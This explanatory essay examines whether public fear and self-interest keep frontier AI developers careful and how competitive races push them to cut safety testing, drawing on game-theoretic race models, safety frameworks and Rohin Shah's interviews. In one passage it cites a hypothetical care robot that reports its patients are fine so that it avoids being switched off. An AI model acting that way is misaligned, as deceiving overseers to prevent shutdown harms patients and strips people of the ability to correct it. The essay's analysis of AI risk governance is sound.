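# Public fear of AI as a force for caution, and whether companies would cut safety corners without a race

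## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Public fear of artificial intelligence (AI) may make companies and governments careful about which AI systems they release. A related claim is that a company would skip safety measures only under unusual pressure, such as a race with rivals or a war. Both claims mainly concern frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts and published in February 2026, risk management in AI remains largely voluntary, and only a few regulatory regimes have begun to turn parts of it into law. There may therefore be little else to keep a developer careful if public fear and self-interest do not.

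Suppose a company has a finished model, and its published policy calls for six more weeks of safety testing before release. A rival is about to release a model of similar ability, perhaps within days. Surveys show that the public is worried about AI. The managers can finish the tests, or they can shorten them and release now. The dispute is over how much, if at all, public fear makes the managers more willing to wait and the rival's coming release makes them less willing.

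### From training to release

Developers first gather and clean vast amounts of text, images and other data. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from that data, which takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers shape the model's behaviour by rewarding some outputs and penalising others, and they repeatedly test and adjust it. They then add other software, such as filters that block harmful requests, and deploy the system, sometimes only within the company and sometimes to customers or the general public. After release, they monitor how people use it and fix problems.

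The company in the example controls whether the public can use the finished model, but its own staff may already be using it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, leading companies have internal systems more capable than any available to the public. Delaying a release therefore does not necessarily keep a model out of use.

Before a company releases a model, staff and outside testers run evaluations to find out whether the model can, for instance, help a novice make a biological weapon. "Red teams" act as attackers and look for ways around the model's restrictions. A company can reduce this work without cancelling it. A red team's findings depend on who belongs to it, how many rounds of attack it gets and which tools the model may use, so cutting testing from six weeks to two can produce a clean result that is only weak evidence that the model is safe.

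The company also chooses how many people get access at first. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists gradual, gated and hosted release among the options that may suit different levels of risk. Under hosted release, the model stays on servers the developer controls. A company takes a short cut here if it gives everyone access on the first day. Publishing the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, is the most extreme form of this short cut because nobody can recall them afterwards.

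Other measures cost money for as long as the model is in use. Security keeps thieves from copying the weights, and monitoring identifies users who misuse the model so that the company can close their accounts. Customers see little of either, so a company can easily cut back on both without customers noticing. Developers also usually publish a "model card" or "system card" with a new model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes these cards as the main way developers disclose what a model can do, where it fails and what safeguards it has. A company in a hurry can publish the card late or include little detail.

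A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which tests and safeguards a model needs before further development or release. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. Many are built around if-then commitments, such as a promise to put stated safeguards in place if tests show that a model could give real help to a novice weapon-maker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes some that go further, including a Meta framework that rules out release at a "high" level of risk and an OpenAI framework that requires development to halt at the "critical" level until safeguards meet a set standard.

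The people who apply these rules work for the company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's then-current policy, which left the decision to the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer". They had to share their decision with the board and a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. So one of the two people who would rule on the last six weeks of testing also answers for the company's sales. No standard outside audit checks compliance, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* says it is unclear whether such commitments would hold under pressure.

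### Cutting a corner, and deciding against a test

A company cuts a safety corner when it skips, shortens or weakens a safety measure that the company itself, its published policy or accepted practice calls for. Dropping a test is not always cutting a corner, because the test may not be worth the time and money it takes.

A little arithmetic helps to separate the two. Let p be the chance that the last six weeks of testing would uncover a fault that the company could repair and that would otherwise lead to a serious accident. Let L be what the accident would cost the company, and D what six weeks of delay would cost it. A company that looked only at its own accounts would finish the tests when

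p × L > D

With made-up figures of 1 in 100 for p and $10 billion for L, the tests are worth $100 million to the company. It will finish them if delay costs $60 million, but not if the rival's release raises that cost to $300 million.

A company that honestly decides against a test bases that decision on p. Its engineers may find that the remaining weeks of testing only repeat earlier work. Then p is close to zero, and the company would drop those weeks whatever its rival was doing, and for its next model too. The company is cutting a corner if it drops tests that its policy still calls for when p is unchanged and only D has risen.

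Outsiders will often have trouble telling these cases apart. Insiders may too, since a manager who badly wants to release has a motive to believe that p is small. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, warn that a company may under-invest in safety because it is over-confident about its system. That is an error rather than a cut corner, though the damage could be the same. Another complication is that some companies, when they state how much risk they will accept, count only marginal risk, the danger that a new model adds to what existing models already pose. By that measure, a rival's release can immediately make a company's own model look safer, although nobody has learned anything new about that model.

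The inequality also leaves out external harm, the part of an accident's cost that falls on people other than the firm that caused it. Add $40 billion of external harm to the figures above, and the tests are worth $500 million to everyone combined, which is more than the $300 million that delay costs the company when the rival is close. (This ignores what users lose by getting the model later.) A company can therefore weigh its own costs honestly and still test less than the public would want. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a panel of 272 experts described a similar mismatch. They held general-purpose AI developers and governance bodies most responsible for dealing with AI risks, and judged users and the general public most vulnerable to them.

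Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, narrows the gap by moving some of the external harm into L. It can't move all of it, because victims may struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice, or to work out whether the model's developer or the business that built a product on it is responsible. Askell and colleagues also observe that a company that cannot pay for losses above a certain size has reason to give too little weight to accidents beyond that size.

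### What "absent a race" can mean

A race is a contest in which being first, or not falling behind, is worth so much that delay is itself a loss. A race can be perpetual, with no finish line and each company trying to stay ahead. Not every contest to build a product is a race. Askell and colleagues concede that being first in AI may bring no great advantage, because latecomers can use the front-runner's research and learn from its market. In that case, D stays low even when a company has a close rival.

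The claim that companies would not cut corners "absent a race" is about what they would do if the pressure on D went away. That pressure could go away in at least three ways, and companies might not behave the same way in each case.

If the example has no rival, the lone developer loses some weeks of income by waiting, but no ground to a competitor. Askell and colleagues expect that a company certain of being first would invest in safety to the extent that regulators, liability law and the market reward it for doing so. But if no competitor can ever enter, customers have nowhere else to go, and they think this would probably reduce the market's reward for safety, though not eliminate it. Removing the rival therefore lowers both D and L. The developer might finish its six weeks because it has no reason to hurry, or skimp on them because few people can punish it.

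If the rival returns and an agreement binds both companies to finish their tests, customers still have a choice, so L holds up better than it does for the single developer. Neither company falls behind the other by waiting. They can still compete on everything the agreement leaves out, including other safety measures. Whether they finish the six weeks of testing depends on whether each believes the other will.

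Agreements of this kind are at an early stage. The heads of rival companies said in September 2026 that AI development needed to slow down, though the headline of ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) added that putting this into practice was harder. Later that month, six American companies signed a White House accord with commitments that *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as voluntary. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the signatories had since agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, thinks promises are not enough. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he wrote in an essay covered by Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026),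 a repost of an Axios article.

The remaining possibility is a company so far ahead that its rivals hardly matter for the moment. A lead is the time or capability by which one developer is ahead of the next, and a company can use it for testing. Six weeks of testing would take up only a small part of a twelve-month lead. Askell and colleagues, drawing on economic work on perpetual races, note that the larger the gap, the less incentive the front-runner has to trade safety for speed. But the restraint lasts only while the company is ahead and knows it.

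Long leads have also become rare. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite measure of what language models can do, for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that no model since has led for as long. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes at the top since February 2024 and puts the median stay there at about seven weeks. These figures describe models, not companies, so they are only a rough guide to how far one developer is ahead of another. Still, the six weeks of testing in the example would take up most of the time a typical leading model stays in front.

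So evidence about one of these situations does not carry over to the others. Carelessness by a monopolist would prove little about how a company with a one-year lead would behave. Nor would a leading company's patience show much about whether an agreement among equally matched companies could last.

### How public fear could reach the decision

Public concern means the worry about AI that people report in surveys, and fear means the stronger forms of that worry. Neither changes what a company does unless someone acts on it or the company expects someone to.

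Public fear can influence companies most directly through their customers. Worried customers may prefer a careful supplier or pay a careless one less, and an accident can damage a company's reputation. These pressures depend on customers being able to tell careful companies from careless ones. Askell and colleagues doubt that they can, because the inner workings of these models are hard to interpret even for people with technical training. In the example, few buyers would ever learn that the tests had stopped after two weeks.

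Staff would learn of it, and they can object, resign or talk to the press. A company that depends on scarce researchers has to take that seriously. According to the article that Ya Libnan reposted, Axios reported in November 2026 that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their most powerful internal models could no longer be safely released. That worry may come entirely from what employees see at work, so it is not on its own a sign that public fear has any effect. Investors can also put pressure on a company. Those who expect lawsuits or new laws have a reason to favour delay, though they also have a reason to favour sales.

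Courts affect L both after an accident and before it, since a company will plan for the damages it expects to pay. Liability does not depend on fear, but fear could increase it slightly if frightened people sue more readily, or if judges and juries demand more care from the makers of a product they think is dangerous.

The route through voters and lawmakers has the most steps. Public concern needs salience, which is how much an issue matters to people relative to other issues, for instance when they vote. It must also become regulatory demand, meaning public support for binding rules on AI. This differs from worry, because a person can fear AI and still distrust the government to regulate it. Lawmakers must then pass a law, and somebody must enforce it. The strongest remedy this route can produce is a rule that forbids release until the tests are complete, whatever the values of p, L and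 D. Laws already in force can require much less. California's SB 53, for example, requires frontier developers to disclose how they manage risk. Companies may also act before any law passes, hoping that visible care will prevent a stricter one.

Public fear can also work against caution. A company that expects an outcry over a bad test result has a reason to publish less about its tests, or to run fewer of them.

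### Three views of the six weeks

One view is that fear and self-interest keep companies careful, because a serious accident would ruin the company along with its victims and turn a frightened public against it. On this view, only extraordinary pressure could make managers release early. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made the argument from self-interest in a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, saying that organisations building AI would probably take care because they would not survive human extinction either. A second view is that most companies would prefer to finish their tests, but competition makes them release early because each expects the others not to wait. A third view is that a company with no rivals would still cut the six weeks short, because too much of the harm falls on other people and because budgets, deadlines and habit gradually weaken safety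 measures in any business.

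## The view that fear and self-interest keep firms careful

The optimistic view holds only if an accident would ruin the developer and turn the public against it. AI systems must also fail in small ways before they fail in large ones, so the company gets some warning, and engineers who see the small failures must repair the causes and not only the symptoms. If all of this is true, managers who skip the last six weeks of testing are acting against their own interests.

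Public fear played no part in Rohin Shah's version of the argument, which rests on self-interest and on how he expects AI to develop.

### A catastrophe the developer would share

Shah was a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, when AI Impacts interviewed him in August 2019. He estimated about a 90% chance that AI would not cause human extinction even if people who work on long-term risks made no further effort, and called the figure extremely rough. The estimate covered only AI systems that pursue their own goals against human interests, not deliberate misuse by people.

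The interviewers suggested that competition might push developers to build more powerful systems despite safety failures. Shah thought this "somewhat untrue". He thought the analogy people draw with mutually assured destruction failed, because a nuclear power holds back for fear that the other side would destroy it in return, whereas an AI catastrophe would also kill the people who caused it, whatever anyone else did.

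He also doubted that a race to build AI would have a finish line. One developer can be ahead of another, but abilities keep improving and there is no moment at which anyone has won. The exception would be a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate everyone else, and he would be surprised if the first human-level AI gave anyone that. He would be "a bit worried" if the United States and China both came to believe that whoever reached human-level AI first would win everything. Even then, he expected both to see extinction as worse than losing.

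About five months later, Shah restated the argument in his newsletter using game theory. He argued that racing a little faster gives a developer slightly more power over the future but makes extinction slightly more likely, which is a bad trade for each individual developer. Universal caution is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no developer gains by being the only one to abandon it.

Let G be what a developer gains by racing, V the value it puts on survival, and q the amount by which its own racing raises the chance of extinction. It races only if

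G > q × V

Suppose, for illustration, that V is 100 and G is 1. If racing adds two percentage points to the risk, the developer expects to lose 2 and gain 1, so it waits. A rival in the same position waits too. But a developer that believes racing adds only half a point expects to lose only 0.5 for the same gain, so it goes ahead. So does one that accepts the two points but expects a gain of 5. Shah named both conditions, saying he would worry more if the risk were real but not everyone agreed that it was, or if a little more speed made a decisive advantage much more likely.

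The q in this inequality is the developer's own estimate. If five companies can build the system and four think it too dangerous, the fifth may still build it. A commenter on the newsletter called this the "unilateralist's curse", in which it can take only one or a few developers failing to see the problem. Caution therefore depends on the judgement of the most optimistic developer able to build the system, which is a much stronger requirement than developers being sensible on average.

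Extinction is also unusual among accidents because it would kill the people who caused it. The managers with six weeks of tests left may be worrying about a model that helps fraudsters or leaks customers' data, neither of which would kill them. When a commenter pointed out that some AI risks would damage the long-term future without killing everyone soon, Shah agreed that those were more likely, other things being equal, because people would care less about them. Fear of a shared catastrophe deters recklessness only when the harm would reach the people making the decisions. For other harms, a firm's caution depends largely on how much of the harm it has to bear.

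### Small failures and how engineers respond

Shah put more weight on gradual progress than on self-interest. In the AI Impacts interview, he expected AI systems to fail in survivable ways first, and researchers to learn from those failures instead of making superficial fixes and releasing the systems again. Progress could be fast and still count as gradual, as long as there was no sudden jump. If the best system went from below human level to far beyond it within a week, he put the chance of doom at perhaps 70%, with little confidence in the number.

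Shah's example of learning from failure was fairness. Somebody noticed that AI systems treated some groups worse than others, and a great deal of research followed. Companies kept selling the systems in the meantime, and he thought they were right to, because the benefits outweighed the harm. He may well be right, but fairness is a weak precedent for the six weeks because the companies didn't wait for a fix. An example of a company holding back a product until it had fixed the fault would support his case much better.

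Several commenters on Shah's newsletter doubted that AI researchers fix the underlying causes of problems. One described a type of image generator that produced convincing pictures but left out whole classes of image. Researchers took a while to notice, and then mostly applied fixes that did not solve the underlying problem. Shah replied that researchers settle for such fixes when the results don't immediately matter, and asked for an example with bad consequences in the real world. The commenter cited the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian. On the commenter's reading of the official crash report, the software could not reliably tell safe situations from dangerous ones, and the engineers worked around this weakness instead of fixing it.

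Shah's impression was that people who build self-driving cars are extremely safety-conscious because the risks are so obvious. A commenter replied that safety-conscious people would not program a car to delay evasive action after detecting an imminent collision, as Uber had. One crash is weak evidence about the whole industry, and another commenter cited an AI system for cooling data centres that Google and DeepMind had designed very cautiously. Still, the Uber case comes from a field where the risks were obvious and where Shah expected his argument to work well.

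Other harms are much easier to miss. Shah said he would expect an alarming failure if hospitals let the algorithms of the time make complicated decisions about drugs, and he thought it notable that none had happened. A commenter pointed him to a study of an algorithm that allocated extra care. Its designers had given it the wrong objective, which led to worse decisions for many patients. Shah had not heard of it. He then revised his view, saying that people would take the problem seriously if an AI system caused harm "deliberately" and they believed human-level AI was near.

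That is a large concession. The small failure had already happened, and a specialist looking for reasons to expect that people would respond to such failures had not noticed it. Harm may produce no alarm at all when it is spread thinly over many people who cannot see what the algorithm did to others.

Shah thought that whether people ignore a known problem depends on how bad it would be, both for society and for those deciding whether to release a system, and on how compelling the evidence is. He considered the faults of existing systems real but fairly mild. He thought the long-term dangers would be very bad but were not obviously real, and he expected the evidence to improve if they were real. On this account, a developer becomes careful once a harm is both large and clear, which gives little protection while a large harm is still in doubt.

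### What a wary public would add

Adam Gleave, then also a doctoral student at Berkeley, had less faith in researchers. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave* (2019), he said he did not expect them to put much work into safe, reliable systems until they faced "really strong external or commercial pressures to do so". He complained that the field was almost obsessed with flashy results and paid too little attention to reliability. But he expected a huge effort on problems once they became obvious, and he gave a 20–30% chance that safety would take care of itself unless people were completely careless.

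Gleave expected firms to neglect safety where pressure was missing, which complicates the claim that they neglect it only under pressure. He did not welcome every kind of pressure, however, and signs of an arms race, for example between the United States and China, would have made him more pessimistic.

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rely on pressure from markets and regulators to keep firms careful. They expect AI to spread through the economy gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and they argue that carelessness can be bad for business. In self-driving cars, their example, Waymo expanded cautiously and became the leader. Uber had a lax safety culture and ended up selling its self-driving unit, and Cruise, which moved more aggressively than Waymo, fell behind after losing its licence.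 Narayanan and Kapoor think poor safety contributed to both commercial failures.

They do not think markets are enough to keep companies careful. Like Askell and colleagues, they recognise that buyers struggle to judge safety, and they acknowledge that companies in many industries have competed by cutting safety when other people paid for the accidents. They therefore want regulation to make companies pay for the accidents they cause. Self-driving cars also suit their argument well, because a crash happens on a public street, investigators can usually establish which car was involved, and a regulator can take that company's cars off the road. The harm is much harder to investigate when a chatbot gives a thousand people slightly worse medical advice.

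One commenter on Shah's newsletter thought fear mattered most, arguing that the Chernobyl nuclear disaster of 1986 had scared the public and the industry into making reactors very safe. Chernobyl was especially frightening because radiation is invisible, the injuries were horrifying, and the total cost was around $100 billion. The commenter doubted that AI would cause a comparable scare early enough, because by the time a faulty system could frighten people that much, developers might be about to build systems they could not control. Shah thought a far smaller event would be enough, such as a patient dying because a care robot, to avoid being switched off, had reported that all its patients were fine.

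Both of them were describing fear after an accident. For that fear to affect the last six weeks of testing, managers have to anticipate it before an accident happens. Banking offers a model of how that could work. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Shah again in 2026 for the 80,000 Hours podcast, observed that most people know little about how banks fail but badly want to avoid a financial crisis. Politicians share the fear, and they pay for experts who constantly monitor the banks' books. Shah called this "almost exactly" the model he would want for AI. The public would not need to know anything about safety tests, as long as it cared enough to fund people who do.

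### The comparison with energy producers

Another commenter on the newsletter raised probably the most damaging objection to this view. The commenter said that much of the energy industry had ignored warnings about the future risks of some forms of energy production and had actively obscured or played them down. AI companies would have similar reasons to do so. Their profits would be huge and many people would benefit from their products, so early disasters might seem tolerable by comparison. Experts would disagree about how serious the later risks were, and the subject could become as politically divisive as climate change. The commenter allowed that AI might instead resemble nuclear power, in that a few big accidents could stall deployment for quite a while.

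Shah answered that climate change does little personal harm to the heads of energy companies, whereas an AI catastrophe would affect everyone. He also suggested that climate change may have lacked clear warnings. After a strong enough warning about AI, he expected developers to hold off building human-level systems until they had solved the safety problem.

The difference is real, but it helps only once executives believe in the danger, and they have strong commercial reasons to doubt it. Shah accepted that his account depends on common knowledge of the risk, meaning that developers would have to predict that "running this code might lead to all humans dying" and broadly agree on how likely that was. He thought this was achievable because most researchers in the field already accepted that it was dangerous to build such a system without some argument for its safety. They disagreed mainly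 about when such a system would become possible and how much to do beforehand.

In the same discussion, Shah said he had become less optimistic over the previous week about overcoming race dynamics, because of conversations with researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the AI governance group GovAI. He was unsure how far to change his estimate, and he remained broadly optimistic.

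### Shah's view from inside a developer

By 2026 Shah was head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human-level ability across a wide range of tasks.) He stressed to 80,000 Hours that he spoke only for himself. He knows the company far better than an outsider could, but working there is also a reason to treat his account of its motives with some care.

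Shah still thought that catastrophe was unlikely and that many problems would be visible in advance. Wiblin said that people who worry about AI often see their relationship with the companies as "adversarial". Shah replied that they would do better to model a company as "apathetic", though he preferred to say "well motivated but can only do a few things". A model like Google's Gemini has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, including speed, languages and following instructions, and a change that improves safety can unexpectedly make something else worse. A company can therefore pass over a safety measure that nobody there opposes.

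Companies also have limited time for safety tests. Shah told 80,000 Hours that a company wants to release a finished model as soon as it can, so requiring tests before release gives it a strong incentive to make them quick. Staff can ask for more time, but only up to a point. He doubts that every test has to happen between finishing a model and releasing it. Abilities grow fairly smoothly, so a company can test an earlier model and leave a safety margin, although harmful tendencies may change from one model to the next and need fresh checks. His account counts somewhat against the claim that only extraordinary pressure cuts into safety work, because the hurry he describes is routine, though rivals may be responsible for much of it.

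According to Shah, Google DeepMind did not at first try to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's restrictions, because its models were too weak for any misuse that worried it. Outsiders took the success of jailbreaks as evidence that companies could not control their models. Now that its models are stronger, Google DeepMind does try to stop jailbreaks. This fits the optimistic view, since the company responded when the stakes rose. But a company that had misjudged the stakes would have behaved the same way until something went wrong.

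Google DeepMind also used to survey its researchers about AI risk and ask what had changed their minds on safety. As Shah recalled to 80,000 Hours, all but one of the answers named an advance in what AI could do, such as GPT-4. That is a little surprising if people are supposed to learn from small failures, and it gives no sign that public alarm had changed the researchers' minds either. However, the survey covered only researchers' beliefs, and the executives who decide on releases may respond to other things.

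Shah's team can only advise. If it thinks a launch is unsafe, it can raise the matter with senior managers, but Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would have the final say. Shah does not expect published commitments to bind a company that wants to abandon them. He puts more trust in outside auditors who have real access to the company, time to study the details, and none of the biases that come with working there.

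## The view that competition is what makes firms cut corners

Managers who want to finish the last six weeks of tests may still release early because they expect their rival to. On this view, safety can suffer even if nobody in charge is careless or greedy. Shah's argument depended on what a developer risks by racing, but economists and game theorists who study races also consider what a developer loses by holding back while others go ahead.

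### Why each company would release early

Askell and colleagues, all of whom worked at OpenAI at the time, describe a collective action problem. Every company would be better off if all of them were careful, but each has a reason to be careless because of what it expects the others to do. When one company speeds up by spending less on safety, its rivals can expect to finish further behind, so they have a reason to spend less too. Once they have all done this, their relative positions are roughly what they would have been anyway, but their systems are riskier. They could keep cutting safety spending until winning is barely worth anything.

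Some made-up payoffs illustrate this for the two companies in the example. Each gets 10 if both finish their tests and 4 if both release early. If only one finishes, it gets 0 and the other gets 12. Each company does better by releasing early whatever its rival does (12 against 10, or 4 against 0), so both release early and get 4. Trust doesn't help, because a company that is certain its rival will finish its tests still does better by releasing early.

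Now suppose that customers or courts punish a company for being the only careless one, so that it gets 8 instead of 12. A company that expects its rival to wait now prefers to wait as well, though it would still release early if it expected the rival to do so. Let t be the chance it gives to the rival finishing its tests. It finishes its own if

10t > 8t + 4(1 − t)

which means that t must be above two thirds. If the only careful company got 2 instead of 0, t would only have to be above one half.

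Askell and colleagues list five conditions that favour cooperation. One is trust, and the other four concern these payoffs: a larger reward when everyone is careful, a smaller loss for being the only careful company, a smaller gain for being the only careless one, and a worse result when everyone is careless. Public fear could affect several of them. For instance, if one accident would turn people against the whole industry, companies can expect less than 4 when all of them are careless.

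Treating competition as a single round probably makes the problem look worse than it is. Companies release models repeatedly, so a company that cuts corners on safety this year can expect its rival to do the same next year. Askell and colleagues point out that very rapid progress would weaken this restraint, because the companies might not interact often enough for retaliation to matter.

They also ask why drug companies, which gain a lot by reaching the market early, do not abandon safety in the same way. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers make drug companies pay for more of the harm they cause. If so, competition is dangerous mainly where other people bear the cost of accidents.

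### How a leader chooses its level of safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far a race would reduce safety. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first powerful AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

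Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − Δ, so that is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s × (1 − e). It therefore overtakes if

s − Δ > s × (1 − e)

or, more simply, if s > Δ/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses

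s = min(1, Δ/e)

This agrees with the formula that Armstrong and colleagues give.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, which leaves a 50% chance of disaster. To win, the follower would have to cut its own safety to 0.2, which would give it an expected payoff of 0.2. It can expect the same payoff by losing (0.5 × 0.4), so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader raised its safety to 0.7, the follower could win with a safety level of 0.4, for an expected payoff of 0.4, compared with 0.28 from losing. It would then overtake, and the leader would lose the race. If enmity were halved to 0.3, the same lead would be enough for the leader to choose full safety.

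The follower's willingness to gamble limits the leader's caution here. The leader may be terrified of a disaster and still accept a 50% chance of one, because the alternative is to let a less careful team win. To reduce enmity, Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging into joint projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* analyses another option, in which companies promise to donate a large share of any extreme profits. The winner would keep less of those profits, so a company would have less to fear from losing.

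### More teams and more information

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a ceiling, µ. When µ is high, capability mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by skimping on safety. When µ is close to zero, capability hardly matters, and the only equilibrium is for every team to take no precautions.

Suppose that n teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. They all choose the same level of safety, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by about ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so the expected gain is εse/µ. The cost is the extra risk in cases where it would have won anyway, which comes to ε/n. These balance when

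s = µ/(e × n)

with s capped at 1. Below that cap, twice as many teams means half as much safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With e = 1 and µ = 2, the three formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
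| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams increases the danger in all three rows, but it reduces the danger when teams know only their own capability and capability matters enough. In that case the weak teams take the risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, which becomes less likely as the number of teams grows.

Information is harmful here because a leader that knows it has a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead, while a team that knows nothing can respond only to the average case. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI developers in 2013 were nearly this ignorant, since nobody knew how hard the problem was or which approach would work. Developers can now compare their models on public benchmarks, which puts them nearer the bottom row.

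Askell and colleagues, by contrast, want companies to be more open, because a company that reveals its intentions and safety work is easier to trust. The two positions are compatible in principle, since one concerns what a company can build and the other whether it will keep its word. In practice, rivals can also learn a good deal about a new model's abilities from a detailed report on its dangers.

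### Why the model cannot settle the case without a race

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team with no rivals would always win and its expected payoff would be s, so it would choose s = 1. But this follows directly from the model's assumptions. Safety takes no money or time and only weakens a team's position in the race, while a disaster wipes out the team's entire payoff, so a lone developer has nothing to gain by taking a risk.

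Different assumptions can give the opposite answer. Suppose a lone developer would have to spend 0.3 in money and staff time to be fully safe, but would lose only 0.2 in a disaster because outsiders bear the rest of the harm. Each added precaution would then require more spending than it saves the developer, so the developer would take none.

In the model, teams that would be perfectly safe if left alone sometimes take no precautions when they race. This shows that a race can be enough on its own to cause recklessness. It does not support the claim that companies would be careful without a race, because the model assumes from the start that teams would be.

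### When speed has a value of its own

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race of many rounds, in which firms earn a little each round and compete for a much larger prize at the end. A safe firm pays a small cost every round. An unsafe firm avoids that cost and works v times as fast, but with probability r it suffers a disaster that destroys everything it has earned. If others catch it in any round, it also earns nothing from that round. In the simulations, 100 firms tended to copy whichever strategy earned more.

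If the prize is near, it matters far more than the income along the way. Two safe firms share it. Two unsafe firms also share it, but they get there v times as fast, and each keeps its share with probability 1 − r. Han and colleagues measure earnings per round, so the firms do better if both are safe when 1 > v(1 − r), which is the same as

r > 1 − 1/v

An unsafe firm that faces a safe one takes the whole prize, however, which makes carelessness tempting even at higher risks. The firms settle on safety only if

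r > 1 − 1/(3v)

If unsafe firms are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, the thresholds for the risk of disaster are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, disaster is so likely that firms choose safety without outside pressure. Between 33% and 78%, they would all earn more if they were all safe, but they all become unsafe by copying the most successful firms. This collective action problem gets worse with more firms, because a single unsafe one is enough to beat the rest. In a large enough race, the range of risks at which firms choose safety by themselves disappears.

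When the risk from skipping safety is below 33%, the firms earn more if they all skip it, and rivalry explains little of this. If time is worth money, a firm can have the same reason to cut corners without any rival. It would get the whole prize either way, but it would get it 1.5 times as fast by skipping safety, and it would accept a risk of up to 33% to do so.

Han and colleagues call this range the "innovation zone" and warn that safety rules within it could do harm. But they measure welfare by the average earnings of the firms in the race. People who would suffer from the disaster but not share the prize would want precautions at a much lower risk than 33%.

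If the prize is a long way off, firms depend more on their income in each round, and most stay safe unless the risk of disaster is small. The chance of being caught matters more than speed. Firms can even be more cautious than is good for their earnings. Beliefs about timing therefore matter, since the same companies could be careful while they think the prize is decades away and reckless once they think it is close.

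### A disaster that would reach everyone

Shah argued that every developer has a reason to hold back when a catastrophe would kill everyone. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a gloomier conclusion about a similar danger in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. Firms in their model divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

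Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it had joined the race, so it might as well race and "hope to be the one that wins".

Shah's inequality, in which q is the risk a developer adds by racing, helps show where the two accounts differ. A developer that races while everyone else holds back adds a lot of risk, so caution makes sense for it, but a tenth developer adds very little if nine others are already racing. So q can be small even when all ten developers agree that the technology is extremely dangerous. It may be stable for all of them to hold back and also stable for all of them to race, and a shared fear of extinction does not determine which happens.

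The Chicago result describes the effect of adding firms and does not imply that a single firm would be safe enough. In this model, safety work delays AGI, so a firm without rivals would still have to choose between a safer system and an earlier one. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but when there are few firms they may also reduce the danger, because each firm can do more safety work. Dziuda therefore suggested limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

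Models differ on how much the number of rivals matters. Polborn (2025) studied players who compete through an unsafe activity that would destroy them all if it passed an unknown limit. In this model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, but adding more makes the players less reckless. The most reckless player determines which levels of activity can last, and everyone ends up at the same level. This resembles the unilateralist's curse that worried Shah's critics.

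*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines two firms that can change their speed at any moment, from a complete pause to a full race. Once the leading firm's capability passes a safety threshold, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits becomes possible. Equally capable firms can both pause when they are slightly above the threshold, but they race when they are far above it. Faster safety research may not change this, because constant racing by both firms can remain an equilibrium even when safety improves almost as fast as capability. Pausing is easier to sustain if the firms bear some of society's losses, which liability is meant to make them do.

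Competition can also slow companies down. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) compare rival companies with companies that maximise their joint profits. Rivals may release too early to gain the advantage of being first, especially if their technologies are similar. But they may also wait for someone else to release first, so that they can learn from that company's experience at no cost to themselves. In the example, the company with six weeks of tests left might welcome its rival's release if it expected the lessons to be worth more than the lost sales.

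### Races between states

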